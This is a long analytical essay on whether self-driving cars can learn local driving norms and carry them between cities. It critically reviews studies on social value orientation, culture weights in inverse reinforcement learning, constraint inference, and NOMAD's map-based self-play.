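Psychologists describe a similar trade-off with social value orientation, an angle φ that measures how a person weighs benefits to self against benefits to others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply it to drivers:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

At 0° the driver is egoistic and ignores the other person's reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and counts both rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only the other's. At −45° the driver is competitive and benefits from the other's loss. If letting a car merge reduces a driver's reward by 2 points and gives the merging driver 5, letting it merge is worthwhile for a driver at any angle above about 22°.

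An automated car can estimate the angle as it drives. It predicts what the other driver would do at each of several angles and keeps the angle whose prediction best matches what the driver does. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges into congested traffic in the NGSIM data. Compared with a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes, modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers reduced the prediction error by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each encounter reduced it by 18%, and letting the angle change during the encounter reduced it by 25%.

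The changing angle predicts well, but it is hard to read a norm from it. In one merge, a driver on the highway looked egoistic at first, then prosocial a few seconds later when dropping back to open a gap, then egoistic again after the other car was in. Merging drivers as a group looked more competitive than drivers already in the lane, though the same person could be in either position on the same trip. If the cameras in one city covered more slip roads than in another, its drivers could look more selfish even if the drivers in both cities were identical. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* also notes that game-theoretic models assume rational drivers who maximise a utility. A driver who closes a gap through inattention would look egoistic or competitive in such a model.

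Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, use the angle to infer whether a driver will yield to a car changing lanes. Their evidence is 36 conflicts from US Highway 101, in which the other driver yielded 16 times and passed 20 times. They split these conflicts into 2,196 frames a tenth of a second apart, but successive frames of one conflict are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is much closer to 36.

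They also replace the rewards with distances travelled:

φ = arctan(other car's progress / own progress)

Under this formula, two cars side by side at the same speed both score 45°, whatever their drivers intend. A driver stuck in a queue at 10 metres per second, next to a car doing 15, scores 56° and would be rated as generous. Wang and colleagues labelled drivers as yielding based partly on who went first and partly on this same score. They then report that yielding drivers had higher scores, which the labelling partly guarantees.

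The lane-changing system, which was given an estimate of how likely another car was to yield, collided in 7.52% of 5,000 simulated runs. Collision rates for five other learning methods ranged from 14.84% to 20.98%. The improvement suggests that estimating whether another car will yield is useful. But the other simulated vehicles followed standard formulas for car-following and lane-changing, so the result doesn't show that the system can predict whether human drivers will yield on Highway 101, let alone in another city.

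### Moving preferences to another country

None of these studies learned preferences in one place and adjusted them for another. *Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* applied inverse reinforcement learning in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, but to encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles, so it is a poor guide to local drivers. Lu and colleagues did try such a transfer, using highway recordings from Germany (highD), China (AD4CHE, a drone dataset) and the United States (NGSIM), because they wanted a method for regions with too few recordings to train a model from scratch.

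Their "data-light inverse reinforcement learning" divides driving into an archetype that drivers everywhere share and a culture that varies. It starts from three equations:

R(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w

Ψ(s, a) = E[Φ(s₀, a₀) + γΦ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Φ(s₂, a₂) + …]

Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w

R is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s. Φ is a list of features of that moment, and w is a list of 12 culture weights. Ψ is the driving archetype, which a neural network computes. It adds up the features expected from then on, with each later step counting for less because γ is 0.9. Q is the total value of the action and combines the archetype with the culture weights.

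The procedure has three steps:

1. Set all 12 culture weights to 1 and train the network for Ψ on the German data.
2. Freeze the network.
3. Refit only the 12 weights, using 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data.

Fitting only 12 numbers is a sensible way to save data, because a small sample can determine them far more easily than it can a whole network. *PPTNet* (2025) reports that AD4CHE contains 5.12 hours of recordings, so 1.33% of it is about four minutes.

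The training looks more like imitation learning than the name suggests. The network receives the car's speed, acceleration and times to collision in eight directions over four frames. It outputs an acceleration, and training reduces the squared difference between that and the recorded driver's acceleration. The weights are harder to interpret than λ. While they are all fixed at 1, only the sum of the 12 features affects Q, so nothing in the equations determines what each feature stands for. A higher weight in China could not be read as more courtesy or less patience.

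Lu and colleagues compared the refitted model with the unchanged German model and with local models trained only on the target country's data. One of their measures was time to collision, the time until two cars would collide at their current speeds. The table gives the typical error in seconds, based on 100 randomly chosen cases from China and the United States.

| Model | China | United States |
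|---|---|---|
| German model with refitted culture weights | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Local model, 80% of local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Local model, 30% of local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |

The refitted model also changed lanes about as often as the recorded drivers, in 32% of Chinese and 29% of American trajectories. Local models trained on 5% of the data changed lanes far too often, in 53% and 56% of trajectories respectively. Lu and colleagues conclude from these results that their method reduces the need for local data by up to 98.67%.

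### Whether the weights measure culture or congestion

The German cars in this comparison mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second, and the Chinese and American cars at 0 to 25. The datasets largely explain this difference. *PPTNet* gives an average speed of about 101 km/h for highD and 29 km/h for AD4CHE, whose creators set out to record congested roads. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that highD contains mainly higher-speed driving and that a dataset with traffic jams would have suited its purpose better. The NGSIM merges that Schwarting and colleagues studied were also into congested traffic. A German driver in a jam near Cologne may accelerate, brake and change lanes much like a driver in a Chinese jam. The refitted weights could therefore reflect the difference between open and crowded roads.

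Although the network receives the car's speed and can respond differently in slow traffic, it had little opportunity to learn what German drivers do in a jam, because it learned the archetype from data with few cars below 15 metres per second. The 12 weights may simply have corrected for that gap.

The local models are a weak comparison too. They are LSTMs, a standard type of neural network for sequences, while the refitted model combines three types of network. When a model refitted with 1.33% of the Chinese data beats an LSTM trained on 80%, the design may explain the result as much as the German archetype does. Lu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's errors to underfitting, because such networks lose the influence of early examples as new ones arrive. That is a reason to try a better local model. A fair test would train their own design from scratch on the same small local sample, and also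 refit a German LSTM.

Some of the printed numbers need checking as well. For China, the paper gives the same error for forward acceleration as for forward speed (5.5 × 10⁻⁷), and the same error for sideways acceleration as for sideways speed (5.8 × 10⁻³). The American figures repeat in the same way, at 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.7 × 10⁻². Speed and acceleration are measured in different units, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for all four pairs to match. Two sample drives, one Chinese and one American, also share three of their four acceleration errors. For the fastest third of Chinese drivers, the refitted model's average speed is 0.3 metres per second too high, which is hard to reconcile with a reported typical speed error of 0.004. These may be copying mistakes, but they affect the evidence for a close fit.

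The unchanged German model also did better than one would expect if driving cultures were far apart. It matched the average speeds of slow, medium and fast Chinese drivers to within 0.3 metres per second, about as well as the refitted model. Its typical error on American drivers' acceleration was slightly smaller than the refitted model's, at 0.40 against 0.46 metres per second squared. Refitting clearly helped with time to collision, but the formula for that measure treats a car pulling away as if it were closing in, so the result is a doubtful guide to how much risk drivers accept.

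Lu and colleagues do not reply to the congestion objection, and they do not mention traffic density in their discussion section. They acknowledge there that the study leaves out traffic regulations, signs and road infrastructure, that it covers only highways in three countries, and that the method needs at least some local data. They last revised the paper on 18 April 2025, three days after first posting it.

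### An experiment to separate them

Separating the effects of culture from those of congestion would take recordings of both free-flowing and congested traffic in each country. Some of these now exist. Berghaus (2024) presents trajectories from a German highway with congestion in one direction. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) covers 4.5 kilometres of expressway in Nanjing, China, during a morning peak, from free flow through the start and end of congestion. *MiTra* covers free-flowing, dense and stop-and-go traffic on a single freeway.

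Researchers could train one archetype on a mixture of German free flow, German congestion, Chinese free flow and Chinese congestion, then fit separate culture weights to each condition, using the same amount of data for each. The individual weights have no clear meaning, so the useful test is to swap them between conditions. If weights from a German jam predict drivers in a Chinese jam as well as weights from another Chinese jam do, the result shows no sign of a cultural difference. If the Chinese weights do better at the same speed and density, culture becomes a more plausible explanation.

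Each country would need several highways, because with only one, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the road. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics* (Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compared car-following across several countries using ten open datasets, which could supply some of these highways. Researchers would also have to match speed limits, numbers of lanes and the share of lorries, much as studies of roundabouts try to match their sites. They should keep whole highways out of the training data, and count lane changes per kilometre driven, because a slow car stays in front of the camera longer and has more time to change lanes.

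It's quite possible that one set of weights would fit all the drivers once the model knew the speed and density of the traffic. If so, there would be little reason to relearn preferences for ordinary following and merging in each city, and more reason to look for constraints that hold in all of them. Cities might still differ in conventions rarely seen on highways, such as who goes first at a junction.

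## The view that norms are constraints, learned once and carried over

Some researchers see unwritten norms mainly as constraints, limits that people respect whatever they are trying to do. A driver hurrying to the airport and a driver out sightseeing have different goals, but both may refuse to squeeze past a cyclist with half a metre to spare. Since these limits change much less than goals do from trip to trip, a model that learns them separately from the goals should be able to apply them on the way to a new destination, and perhaps in a new city, without learning them again.

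Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) argue in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most rewards have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task, such as reaching a destination quickly, is usually easy to state. The things to avoid are hard to list because human drivers know many of them by common sense, such as not endangering passers-by. Many limits also apply to everyone in the same place. All vehicles on a road share its speed limit, for example, so a limit learned from one kind of vehicle should also apply to another.

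Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not separate constraints from goals. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrators avoid some situations because they are forbidden and others because there is nothing to gain there, and that a learned reward treats both alike. Suppose drivers queueing at a junction never block the mouth of a side street, and never take the road to the harbour because none of them is going there. A car with a passenger for the harbour should take the harbour road but still keep the side street clear.

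### How constraint inference works

Constraint inference starts from a known reward and looks for a constraint that would explain why the recorded drivers gave up some of it.

Anwar and colleagues build on the maximum-entropy formula of Ziebart and colleagues, but treat the reward as given and let constraints rule trajectories out:

P(τ) = exp(β · r(τ)) · 1_C(τ) / Z_C

r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and β measures how consistently drivers choose the better option. C is the set of forbidden actions, each paired with the situation in which it is forbidden. The term 1_C(τ) equals 1 if the trajectory contains none of these pairs and 0 otherwise. Z_C plays the same role as Z before.

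Suppose a driver behind a cyclist can squeeze past with half a metre to spare, wait a moment and pass with 1.5 metres, or stay behind until the road widens. The rewards are 0, −1 and −2, and β is 1. With no constraint, the formula predicts that drivers squeeze past 67% of the time, pass with more room 24% of the time and stay behind 9% of the time. If C includes squeezing past, the figures become 0%, 73% and 27%. If 20 recorded drivers all leave more room or stay behind, each of their choices is three times as likely with the constraint as without it, and the whole set is about three billion times as likely. But a single recorded driver squeezing past would rule out the constraint, because that choice has zero probability under it.

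A street contains too many situations to test every possible constraint like this. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace 1_C with a feasibility function, a neural network ζ(s, a) that scores each action a in each situation s between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step is enough to rule it out. Training alternates between a simulated driver and the feasibility function:

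1. Train the simulated driver by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, while almost never doing anything that ζ scores as forbidden.
2. Let it produce a batch of trajectories.
3. Adjust ζ to raise the scores of what the demonstrators did and lower the scores of what the simulated driver did.
4. Return to step 1 with the new ζ, and repeat until the simulated driver behaves like the demonstrators.

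The adjustment in step 3 follows the gradient

∇L = average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over simulated trajectories

When the two sets of trajectories match, the averages cancel and ζ stops changing. Retraining the simulated driver is slow, so the method reuses each batch for several adjustments, reweighting it as ζ changes, until the batch is too out of date.

A further term pushes every score towards 1, so the method tends to learn the smallest set of constraints that explains the recordings. This matters a lot for transfer because forbidding everything that no demonstrator did would fit the recordings very well, but would also forbid most of what a car has to do in a new place.

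The formula is exact only when an action always has the same result. In traffic the result can vary, since the car behind may or may not brake. Baert and colleagues adapt the method to such uncertainty by using causal entropy, which measures the randomness of the driver's choices at each moment but not of what happens next.

### From one robot to another

Anwar and colleagues first tested transfer on simulated robots. A four-legged robot called Ant earned rewards for moving away from its starting point, but the area more than 3 units behind that point was off limits. The method learned this constraint from demonstrations by an Ant that stayed out of that area. They then applied the learned constraint to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a different robot, Point, which was rewarded for circling the starting point at a distance of 10 units.

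Both new robots performed about as well as experts that knew the real boundary. Robots trained with two simpler ways of learning constraints never entered the closed area, but they collected less reward than robots given no constraint at all, apparently because the learned constraints forbade too much. A low number of violations is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right limit, since an overly strict limit also prevents violations.

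This was a fairly easy test of whether a constraint can be transferred, because a boundary in space stays in the same place whatever kind of body approaches it, while a driving norm depends on what other people expect. Point has no legs, so the researchers also had to retrain the feasibility function on position alone, dropping the measurements specific to Ant. Someone moving a constraint between cities would have to make a similar choice about which features mean the same thing in both.

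Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, do without a known reward. Their method infers one overall reward from the demonstrations and splits it in two:

overall reward = task reward + constraint reward

The method uses the task reward to explain as much of the behaviour as possible and treats the remainder as the constraint. In one simulated test, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting the object more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the researchers tested it in 6,000 settings with three types of object. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials. With new objects, it beat the next-best method, by Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%.

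The older method did about as well as some others when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but its success rate fell sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues infer that its constraint still contained parts of the original task. In a separate test, the correlation between the inferred constraint and the true task reward was near zero for their own method and high for the others.

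However, Jang and colleagues chose by hand which features could belong to the task. For the tray, these were its position and destination, an uncontroversial choice. In traffic, the choice of features may determine in advance whether a norm looks like a constraint or a goal. A driver who waits for somebody else appears to be obeying a constraint if the task includes only the driver's own delay, but pursuing a goal if it also includes other people's delay, as in the courtesy model of Sun and colleagues.

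### From turning to going straight

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, tested transfer in simulated driving. Their method, CoCoRL, learned from cars that turned left or right at a four-way junction, and then had to make a car drive straight on. It assumes that all the demonstrators drove safely, but does not require information about what each one wanted.

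CoCoRL describes each demonstrator by a few averages, such as the share of time spent speeding and the share spent too close to another car. Suppose one safe driver speeds 10% of the time and is too close 2% of the time, and another speeds 2% of the time and is too close 12% of the time. Somebody who drove like each of them half the time would speed 6% of the time and be too close 7% of the time. If the true limits apply to these averages or to weighted sums of them, this mixture must be safe too. The safe set consists of all such mixtures:

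f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + λ₂f(π₂) + … + λₖf(πₖ), where no λ is negative and they add up to 1

Here f(π) is the list of averages for a way of driving π, and π₁ to πₖ are the demonstrators. A driver who sped 10% of the time and was too close 12% of the time would fall outside the set, even though each figure occurs among the demonstrators. Such a driver might be acceptable, but the demonstrations don't guarantee it. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set could be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

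The experiments compared CoCoRL with methods that learn a shared penalty and add it to the reward for the new task. Cars using these methods usually avoided crashes, but they broke the speed limit and drove too close to others, and did so considerably more often when the task changed from turning to going straight. Whether a penalty prevents a violation depends on how much reward the car would gain from it.

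Suppose the real limit is that drivers may speed at most 20% of the time, and two drivers both speed exactly that much. Speeding is worth 1 point a minute to the first and 3 points a minute to the second. With a penalty of 2 points a minute, the first would never speed and the second always would. A penalty of 1 or 3 would make one driver indifferent, but no single penalty would give both a reason to speed exactly 20% of the time. Lindner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the limit is zero, a large enough penalty will stop both drivers from speeding, so the objection matters most for norms that people can break now and then.

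CoCoRL drove safely in all the tests, including one in which it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. It also drove well with about 200 demonstrations, but with fewer it sometimes found no acceptable way to drive and defaulted to standing still before the junction, which counted as safe. The safety limits allowed collisions in up to 5% of time steps. They are thresholds for comparing algorithms and are too lenient for real streets.

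The change of task also depended on which features the researchers chose. They described the driving with nine, including whether the car reached its goal by going straight, but used only four to infer constraints: speeding, being too close, colliding and leaving the road. If they had kept the feature for going straight, its value would have been zero in every demonstration and therefore in every mixture, and the safe set would have excluded going straight. CoCoRL carried the limits over because the researchers had already chosen the relevant features, but in a new city those are often unknown. Without a feature for the other driver's headlight flash, for example, CoCoRL could not represent the rule that a Pittsburgh left needs an invitation.

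### Planted limits on a German motorway

The most realistic driving test comes from Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They cut the highD recordings of German motorways into 3,041 scenarios, replaced one car in each with a simulated car and let the surrounding traffic follow its recorded paths. The simulated car had to reach its destination without exceeding 40 metres per second (144 km/h) in one version, and while staying at least 20 metres from other cars in another.

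Liu and colleagues chose both limits themselves. They could not use the human drivers as demonstrators because nobody knows which constraints those drivers respected, so there would have been no correct answer to check the results against. Instead, they trained artificial drivers that were given the limits and used these as demonstrators. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can recover a rule the researchers chose, but it cannot show that the method has discovered a human norm.

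The final limits were also chosen mainly because they made the exercise workable, and had little to do with norms. Lower speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second failed as tests because in many scenarios the car started out faster than that. A distance of 60 metres would have matched the common advice to stay two seconds behind at 30 metres per second, but the artificial drivers kept leaving the road to maintain that gap. They did the same with 40 metres.

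The table shows how often each method broke the planted limit in test drives, and the average reward it collected without breaking it.

| Method | Broke speed limit | Broke distance limit | Reward, speed test | Reward, distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to the reward | 14% | 19% | −19.3 | −17.0 |
| Classifier that separates demonstrations from simulated drives | 33% | 33% | −0.3 | 3.8 |
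| Maximum entropy | 31% | 41% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Maximum entropy with a range of possible constraints | 24% | 31% | −0.9 | 4.6 |

The penalty method broke the limits least often but drove badly and left the road much more often than the others. The other three methods broke the rule in about a quarter to two-fifths of drives, even though the rule was a single number and every demonstrator had been trained to obey it. Their average rewards varied so much between runs that the differences among them mean little. Later methods may do better than these from 2022, but the results don't suggest that finding a real norm in ordinary traffic would be easy.

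Real drivers also break their own norms, so Liu and colleagues tested demonstrations that contained violations on a simulated two-legged robot. They let 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations break the limit, and the trained robots broke it more often as that share rose. The maximum-entropy method held up best, though its performance dropped sharply at 80%. Violations could well be this common in driving. The average following time on highways in Peng and Huang's Ann Arbor data was 1.42 seconds, so if two seconds is a norm there, drivers often break it.

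### Metres or seconds

The form of a constraint also matters a lot, as the 20-metre limit shows. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 20 metres in 0.67 seconds, less than half the Ann Arbor average. At 5 metres per second, in dense city traffic, it takes 4 seconds. A car that kept this distance in such traffic would leave room for others to pull in ahead, and each time it dropped back to restore the gap, it would lose the space again. At a red light, it would stop about four car lengths behind the car in front.

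A limit of 1.5 seconds adapts much better. It requires a gap of 45 metres at 30 metres per second and 7.5 metres at 5 metres per second. It requires no gap when the car is stationary, so it would also need a small fixed distance, but it could plausibly hold on both a motorway and a crowded street.

Recordings from the source city may not show which form is right. At 13.3 metres per second (48 km/h), a car covers 20 metres in 1.5 seconds. If all the recorded cars travelled at about that speed, both limits would fit equally well, and the difference would appear only in a city with slower or faster traffic.

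Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a fixed minimum distance could be "either overly conservative or dangerously lax" depending on conditions such as weather and congestion. They suggest models that adjust the limit from moment to moment. This is sensible, but the source city's data must then cover every condition the limit depends on. Las Vegas gets little rain, so a rain-dependent limit learned there would be based on few examples when applied in Boston.

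### Why behaviour may not identify a constraint

Suppose a driver at a stop line refuses every 4-second gap. The driver may be following a limit that rules out gaps under 5 seconds, or may prefer a comfortable margin and not mind waiting. On a quiet road, the driver would refuse the same gaps in either case. Where queues are long, a driver with a preference would start to accept 4-second gaps as the wait grew, while a driver with a limit would still refuse them. The evidence on whether drivers grow impatient is mixed, so it does not settle which explanation is right.

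Many different pairs of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods avoid this problem by assuming the reward is known. In driving, researchers must therefore decide in advance how much people mind a second of delay. If they set the figure too high, ordinary patience will look like obedience to a constraint. The car would then apply the supposed constraint in a busier city and wait there long after the original drivers would have gone.

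Even when the reward is known, a method can infer the wrong constraints. In the earlier benchmark, Liu, Luo and colleagues also placed forbidden squares in 7-by-7 grids, where they could compare the true and inferred constraints. Most of the methods produced paths that matched the demonstrators' well, yet the inferred constraints differed considerably from the true ones and usually forbade too much. This kind of error doesn't show while the start and destination stay the same, but it matters once the car has a reason to cross a square that nobody needed to cross before, as happens in a new city.

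*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) deals with part of this uncertainty. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the method looks for a constraint that has that probability of being at least as strict as the true one. With few demonstrations, the constraint is very strict and the car performs poorly, so the user knows to collect more. In the paper's lane-change example, the feasibility score represents the share of people who would judge a manoeuvre safe. This is close to the shared expectation that distinguishes a norm from a habit. But the method estimates that share from demonstrations without asking anybody, and its confidence level applies to the source city, so a constraint inferred there with 90% confidence may be one that drivers in the target city have never followed.

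### Moving a constraint to a real city

Researchers do not seem to have published any test that infers a constraint from drivers in one real city and applies it in another. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues notes more generally that researchers have mostly tested learned constraints in simulation and have done little to study how they carry over to real-world control. It also lists local driving styles, along with weather and temperature, among the disturbances that could make a constraint less reliable in a new location, which is a problem for carrying norms between cities.

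Theory offers limited help so far. Lindner and colleagues' guarantee requires that the same limits apply in both settings, and they may not when a car changes city. According to the survey, Yue and colleagues defined the full set of constraints that fit a set of demonstrations in 2024, but mainly for simplified environments with few distinct states.

A related problem is choosing what a safety controller should assume about other drivers. If it has to allow for every nearby car swerving or braking at full force at any moment, the car will hardly move in dense traffic, but assuming too much courtesy may cause a crash. Karen Leung and colleagues have worked on learning "reasonable" assumptions from data. These assumptions are also limits, but they describe what local drivers will do, so they are probably less portable than limits on the car's own behaviour. For example, assuming that nobody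 will cut into a 10-metre gap might be safe in one city but dangerous in another.

Constraints are also a poor fit for conventions about who goes first. A model trained outside Pittsburgh might learn never to turn left across an oncoming car that is about to set off. In Pittsburgh, it would wait even when the oncoming driver invited it to turn, which would annoy the people behind but endanger nobody. A model trained in Pittsburgh might learn a looser constraint that allows the turn when the other driver invites it. Elsewhere, it could treat a flash of the headlights as an invitation when the driver meant it as a warning. Strict constraints are therefore safer to carry over than loose ones, although a car that followed only the strictest constraint from every city might seldom get through a busy junction.

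Researchers could first test whether a limit carries over between cities without building a new driving model. If it does, drivers in the target city should break it about as rarely as source-city drivers left out of the training data, even when breaking it would save a lot of time. The INTERACTION recordings of roundabouts in the United States, Germany and China would be a reasonable place to start, if the researchers matched traffic speeds and densities. The limits that pass would quite possibly be those almost all drivers respect, such as leaving enough room to stop, and a general driving model trained on several cities might learn those anyway.

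## The view that a map and a general driving model are nearly enough

If drivers everywhere respect much the same limits, a car that moves to a new city may mostly need to learn the roads there. A person from Boston who rents a car in Singapore finds narrower lanes and traffic that keeps left, but generally copes by watching the road, without first studying thousands of local drivers. Supporters of this view expect the same of a driving model with enough general practice.

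Some of the evidence on norms supports this view. Crosswalk markings accounted for much of the variation in yielding between junctions in Minnesota, and a side road may have produced the convention at the Braunschweig narrowing. The approach would also be practical, because lane maps, speed limits and rough traffic counts are cheap and widely available, whereas recording local drivers in every new city is slow and expensive. If the roads explain most of the differences, developers could skip most of the recording.

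Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) make the best experimental case for this view in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They hypothesise that the map determines much of how driving should differ between cities. Their method, NOMAD, lets a model practise on the target city's map without showing it how people drive there.

### How NOMAD works

The main experiment moves a model from Boston to Singapore, using nine-second scenes from the nuPlan recordings:

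1. Train a model by imitation on 3,200 scenes of Boston driving.
2. Build a simulator from Singapore's lane map. For each of 3,200 pieces of the map, a simple program creates eight scenes. It places cars in lanes, gives each a speed based on the local limit, and picks a destination further along the road. It does not prescribe how to get there.
3. Put a copy of the Boston model in every moving car and let the copies practise together for a billion steps, pooling what they learn in one shared model.
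4. Save versions of the model along the way and choose one to use.

The reward has three terms: 1 point for reaching the destination, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. It gives no credit for smooth braking, a comfortable distance or letting somebody else go first. Anything human in the driving has to come from Boston, so Wang and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the Boston model:

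objective = reward from driving − 0.08 × D

D = Σ π₀(a) · log(π₀(a) / π(a)), averaged over the moments of the drive

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the Boston model takes action a in a given situation, and π(a) is the probability that the new model does. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the Boston model passes an obstacle on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. If the new model splits evenly, D is 0.37. If it passes on the right only 10% of the time, D is 1.76, and at 1% it is 3.8. The penalty is therefore much larger for dropping a common Boston habit altogether than for weakening it. Training will still change habits that cause crashes or keep cars from their destinations, but nothing favors changing other habits.

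The simulator used a little information from Singapore traffic. The map lacked speed limits, so Wang and colleagues substituted the highest starting speed recorded on each piece of road, and they estimated traffic density from the same recordings. Posted limits could replace the recorded speeds, and traffic sensors could supply the density. Moderate errors in the density estimate barely changed the results, although large ones lowered the success rate. Using these recordings seems a minor qualification to the claim that NOMAD needs no local demonstrations.

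### From Boston to Singapore

Wang and colleagues tested the models on 800 recorded Singapore scenes held out of training, with the model controlling every moving vehicle. A drive succeeded if the car came within two metres of the recorded driver's final position in nine seconds. They measured realism with a Waymo benchmark scored from 0 to 1. It compares speed, acceleration, distance to other vehicles and position on the road with those of the human drivers in the same scenes, and gives double weight to collisions and leaving the road.

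| Driver | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston imitation model, unchanged | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Imitation model trained in Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded Singapore drivers, with movements rounded to the model's set of actions | 88.3% | 0.806 |

NOMAD's figures are ranges because some of the saved versions reach more destinations and others drive more realistically. A seven-point gain in success rate comes with a drop of only 0.012 in the realism score.

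The overall failure rate fell from 57.7% to 7.7%. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of drives to 0.9%, those that involved a collision from 3.9% to 0.7%, and drives that ran out of time from 20.5% to 6.5%. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from keeping cars on the road, which is good evidence that road layout matters but not much evidence about norms.

Driving on the left explains less of the Boston model's difficulty in Singapore than one might expect. When Wang and colleagues tested the unchanged model on a mirror image of Singapore, in which traffic kept right, its success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. NOMAD also produced comparable gains in the transfer from Boston to Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic keeps right.

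However, the unchanged model was weak even in Boston, where it was trained, with a success rate of 55.8%. Its success rate was 13.5 points lower in Singapore, while NOMAD added 45 to 52 points. Much of the gain probably came from correcting general weaknesses in a model trained on only 3,200 short scenes, rather than from adapting it to a new city. A company's model, trained on far more driving, would have fewer of these weaknesses to correct.

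### What the map and the human examples contribute

To test whether the target city's map was necessary, Wang and colleagues trained another model only in Boston, first by imitation and then by self-play. In Singapore, it did better than the unchanged imitation model but far worse than NOMAD, and its realism barely improved. Self-play in Boston was therefore not a substitute for self-play on Singapore's map. Part of the gap may be due to less varied training, because this model used recorded Boston scenes while NOMAD used 25,600 generated ones.

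The human examples mattered mainly because they made the driving more like a person's. A model trained from scratch by self-play on the Singapore map, with no imitation and no penalty, reached its destination about 99% of the time, but its realism levelled off between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD.

The comparison that best supports the view is between NOMAD and a model that learned by imitation from 3,200 scenes of Singapore drivers, then practised on both recorded and generated Singapore scenes. That model did only modestly better than NOMAD, and the gap was much smaller than the one between NOMAD and the unchanged Boston model. Wang and colleagues conclude that practice on the map provides most of what local demonstrations normally would.

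That conclusion holds for success and realism as they were measured. Only one of the several parts of the realism score improved much: staying within the road, which rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87. The part about interaction with other vehicles, which is the closest to a norm, stayed roughly level, and the part about speed and acceleration fell from about 0.51 to 0.42.

The cars in the test scenes also had little to negotiate. The median scene contained three vehicles, and typically only half were moving. In the generated scenes used for practice, the typical distance to the nearest vehicle was 124 metres, compared with 27 metres in the recordings. Cars with that much room seldom have to work out who goes first, so local examples of how to do it could hardly have raised the score.

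Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture and social conventions are hard to capture from map structure alone. They note that the realism score does not directly assess signals, horns or courtesy gestures, though their effects may show up in how cars move. They present NOMAD as a way to adapt a model with few resources and do not claim that it is ready for use on real roads.

Self-play can teach a car to yield where failing to yield causes a crash. In one Boston scene, a model trained in Singapore drove into a junction without yielding and hit another car. After NOMAD training, it no longer did. But in Pittsburgh, a car that never let anyone turn left in front of it could still reach its destination and count as a success.

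### A narrow road with two conventions

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that a map is enough. Suppose two cars, one from the north and one from the south, reach a one-lane narrowing at the same moment. Each can go or wait. The points below follow NOMAD's reward, with a small deduction for arriving late.

| | Driver from the south goes | Driver from the south waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver from the north goes** | −0.75 each | North 1, south 0.8 |
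| **Driver from the north waits** | North 0.8, south 1 | 0 each |

Two conventions work equally well here: the driver from the north always goes first, or the driver from the south does. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver can gain by breaking the convention while the other follows it.

The convention that self-play reaches depends on how the cars behave before training. If the other driver goes with probability q, going earns 1 − 1.75q on average and waiting earns 0.8q, so going is better when q is below about 39%. Suppose untrained cars from the north go 50% of the time and cars from the south go 30% of the time. Northern cars do better by going and southern cars by waiting, so training pushes them towards "north first". If the starting figures are swapped, they end up with "south first". Both versions would get a perfect score in their own simulator.

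A "north first" car causes trouble in a town where people let drivers from the south go first. When it comes from the north, it enters the narrowing at the same time as the oncoming local driver, and when it comes from the south, it and the oncoming driver wait for each other. Human drivers would usually brake or wave before anybody got hurt, but the car would be a nuisance at every narrowing.

A map settles some conventions. Because its lanes have directions, NOMAD's simulated cars start and finish on the left in Singapore, and those that keep right soon collide head-on. But a map of a narrowing shows only its width and position, not which driver locals expect to wait. Defenders of the map could reasonably reply that the layout often determines which convention develops, as the side road may have done in Braunschweig. However, simulated cars will develop the same convention only if the layout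 affects them as it affected people, and the map can't show which convention developed by accident.

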